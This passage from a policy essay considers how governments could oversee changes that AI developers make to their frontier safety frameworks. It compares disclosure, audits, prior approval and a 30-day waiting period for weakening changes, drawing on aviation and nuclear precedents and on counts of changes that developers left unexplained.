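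For the change summary, Zhu recommends that developers list every material change to a commitment and whether it makes the framework stricter or looser. A redline would do most of this automatically, though it would not show which changes matter or whether they make the framework stricter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. The company also keeps the old text of safety goals that it has completed or "meaningfully modified", according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A law could require other developers to do the same without creating a new kind of document.

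Auditing the deciding unit requires people who can work inside the company for long periods. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) favours a mixed team of employees and outsiders under a chief audit executive, partly because the company could then give different members different levels of access. Such a team could see more than a visiting auditor, but it would still face the pressures that FAA unit members face, so an outside auditor should interview the team's members in private.

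Withdrawing the privilege of self-approval is the hardest element to transfer. A state could require a developer caught misclassifying changes to submit all its framework changes for approval for the next two years. The state would need an office able to approve them, though the workload for one developer would be small. If the developer ignored the office, the state would have to go to court, where a judge might take months to order what the FAA can do by taking back a function it delegated to a company.

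Under a contract, an auditor can resign or refuse to certify, and a developer can promise in advance to delay releases after a failed audit. The board committee in the White House accord could also take the power to decide away from a team that had misused it and give it to another team. That would be a real sanction for the team, but the company would still be judging itself.

### Is publication enough, or should weakening changes wait?

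Some people think this oversight is unnecessary once developers must publish their frameworks. Anyone can compare two public texts, and Zhu did so for twelve pairs of versions without a subpoena. The Midas Project runs a public tracker that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. A detailed rule adopted early might also lock in the wrong practices. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, in which acting too soon risks ineffective policy and waiting leaves society exposed. They see California's disclosures as a way to gather the evidence.

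If every developer published a redline and kept its old versions online, outsiders could find nearly every change to the framework's text, and a state auditor would add little to a review of that text. But developers did not explain their changes more fully after California's law took effect. In the three revisions Zhu examined from before 2026, the explanations omitted 60 per cent of material changes, and in the five from 2026 they omitted 67 per cent. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, especially as it may not have covered all of them. Publication also cannot reveal a replaced test or an exception that appears only in an internal document.

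Others would require prior approval for any change that weakens a commitment. They can point out that 50.59 requires approval for changes that meet any of its eight criteria. The American AI laws allow self-approval without that requirement. The workload would be manageable, since Zhu counted only 121 changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in the seven revisions from 2026.

The main difficulty is that developers who needed permission to loosen a promise would have good reason to promise less in the first place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. An approval rule could leave a company stuck with such commitments. GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their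 own commitments, and publication alone does little to stop them.

A waiting period would partly address both concerns. California already gives developers 30 days after a material change to publish their reasons. For changes that weaken a framework, it could instead require developers to publish the change and their reasons 30 days before it takes effect, with an exception for urgent security fixes. Developers could still loosen a promise without official approval. But outsiders would have a month to read the weaker rule before any model could be released under it, and the attorney general could use that month to ask a court to intervene.
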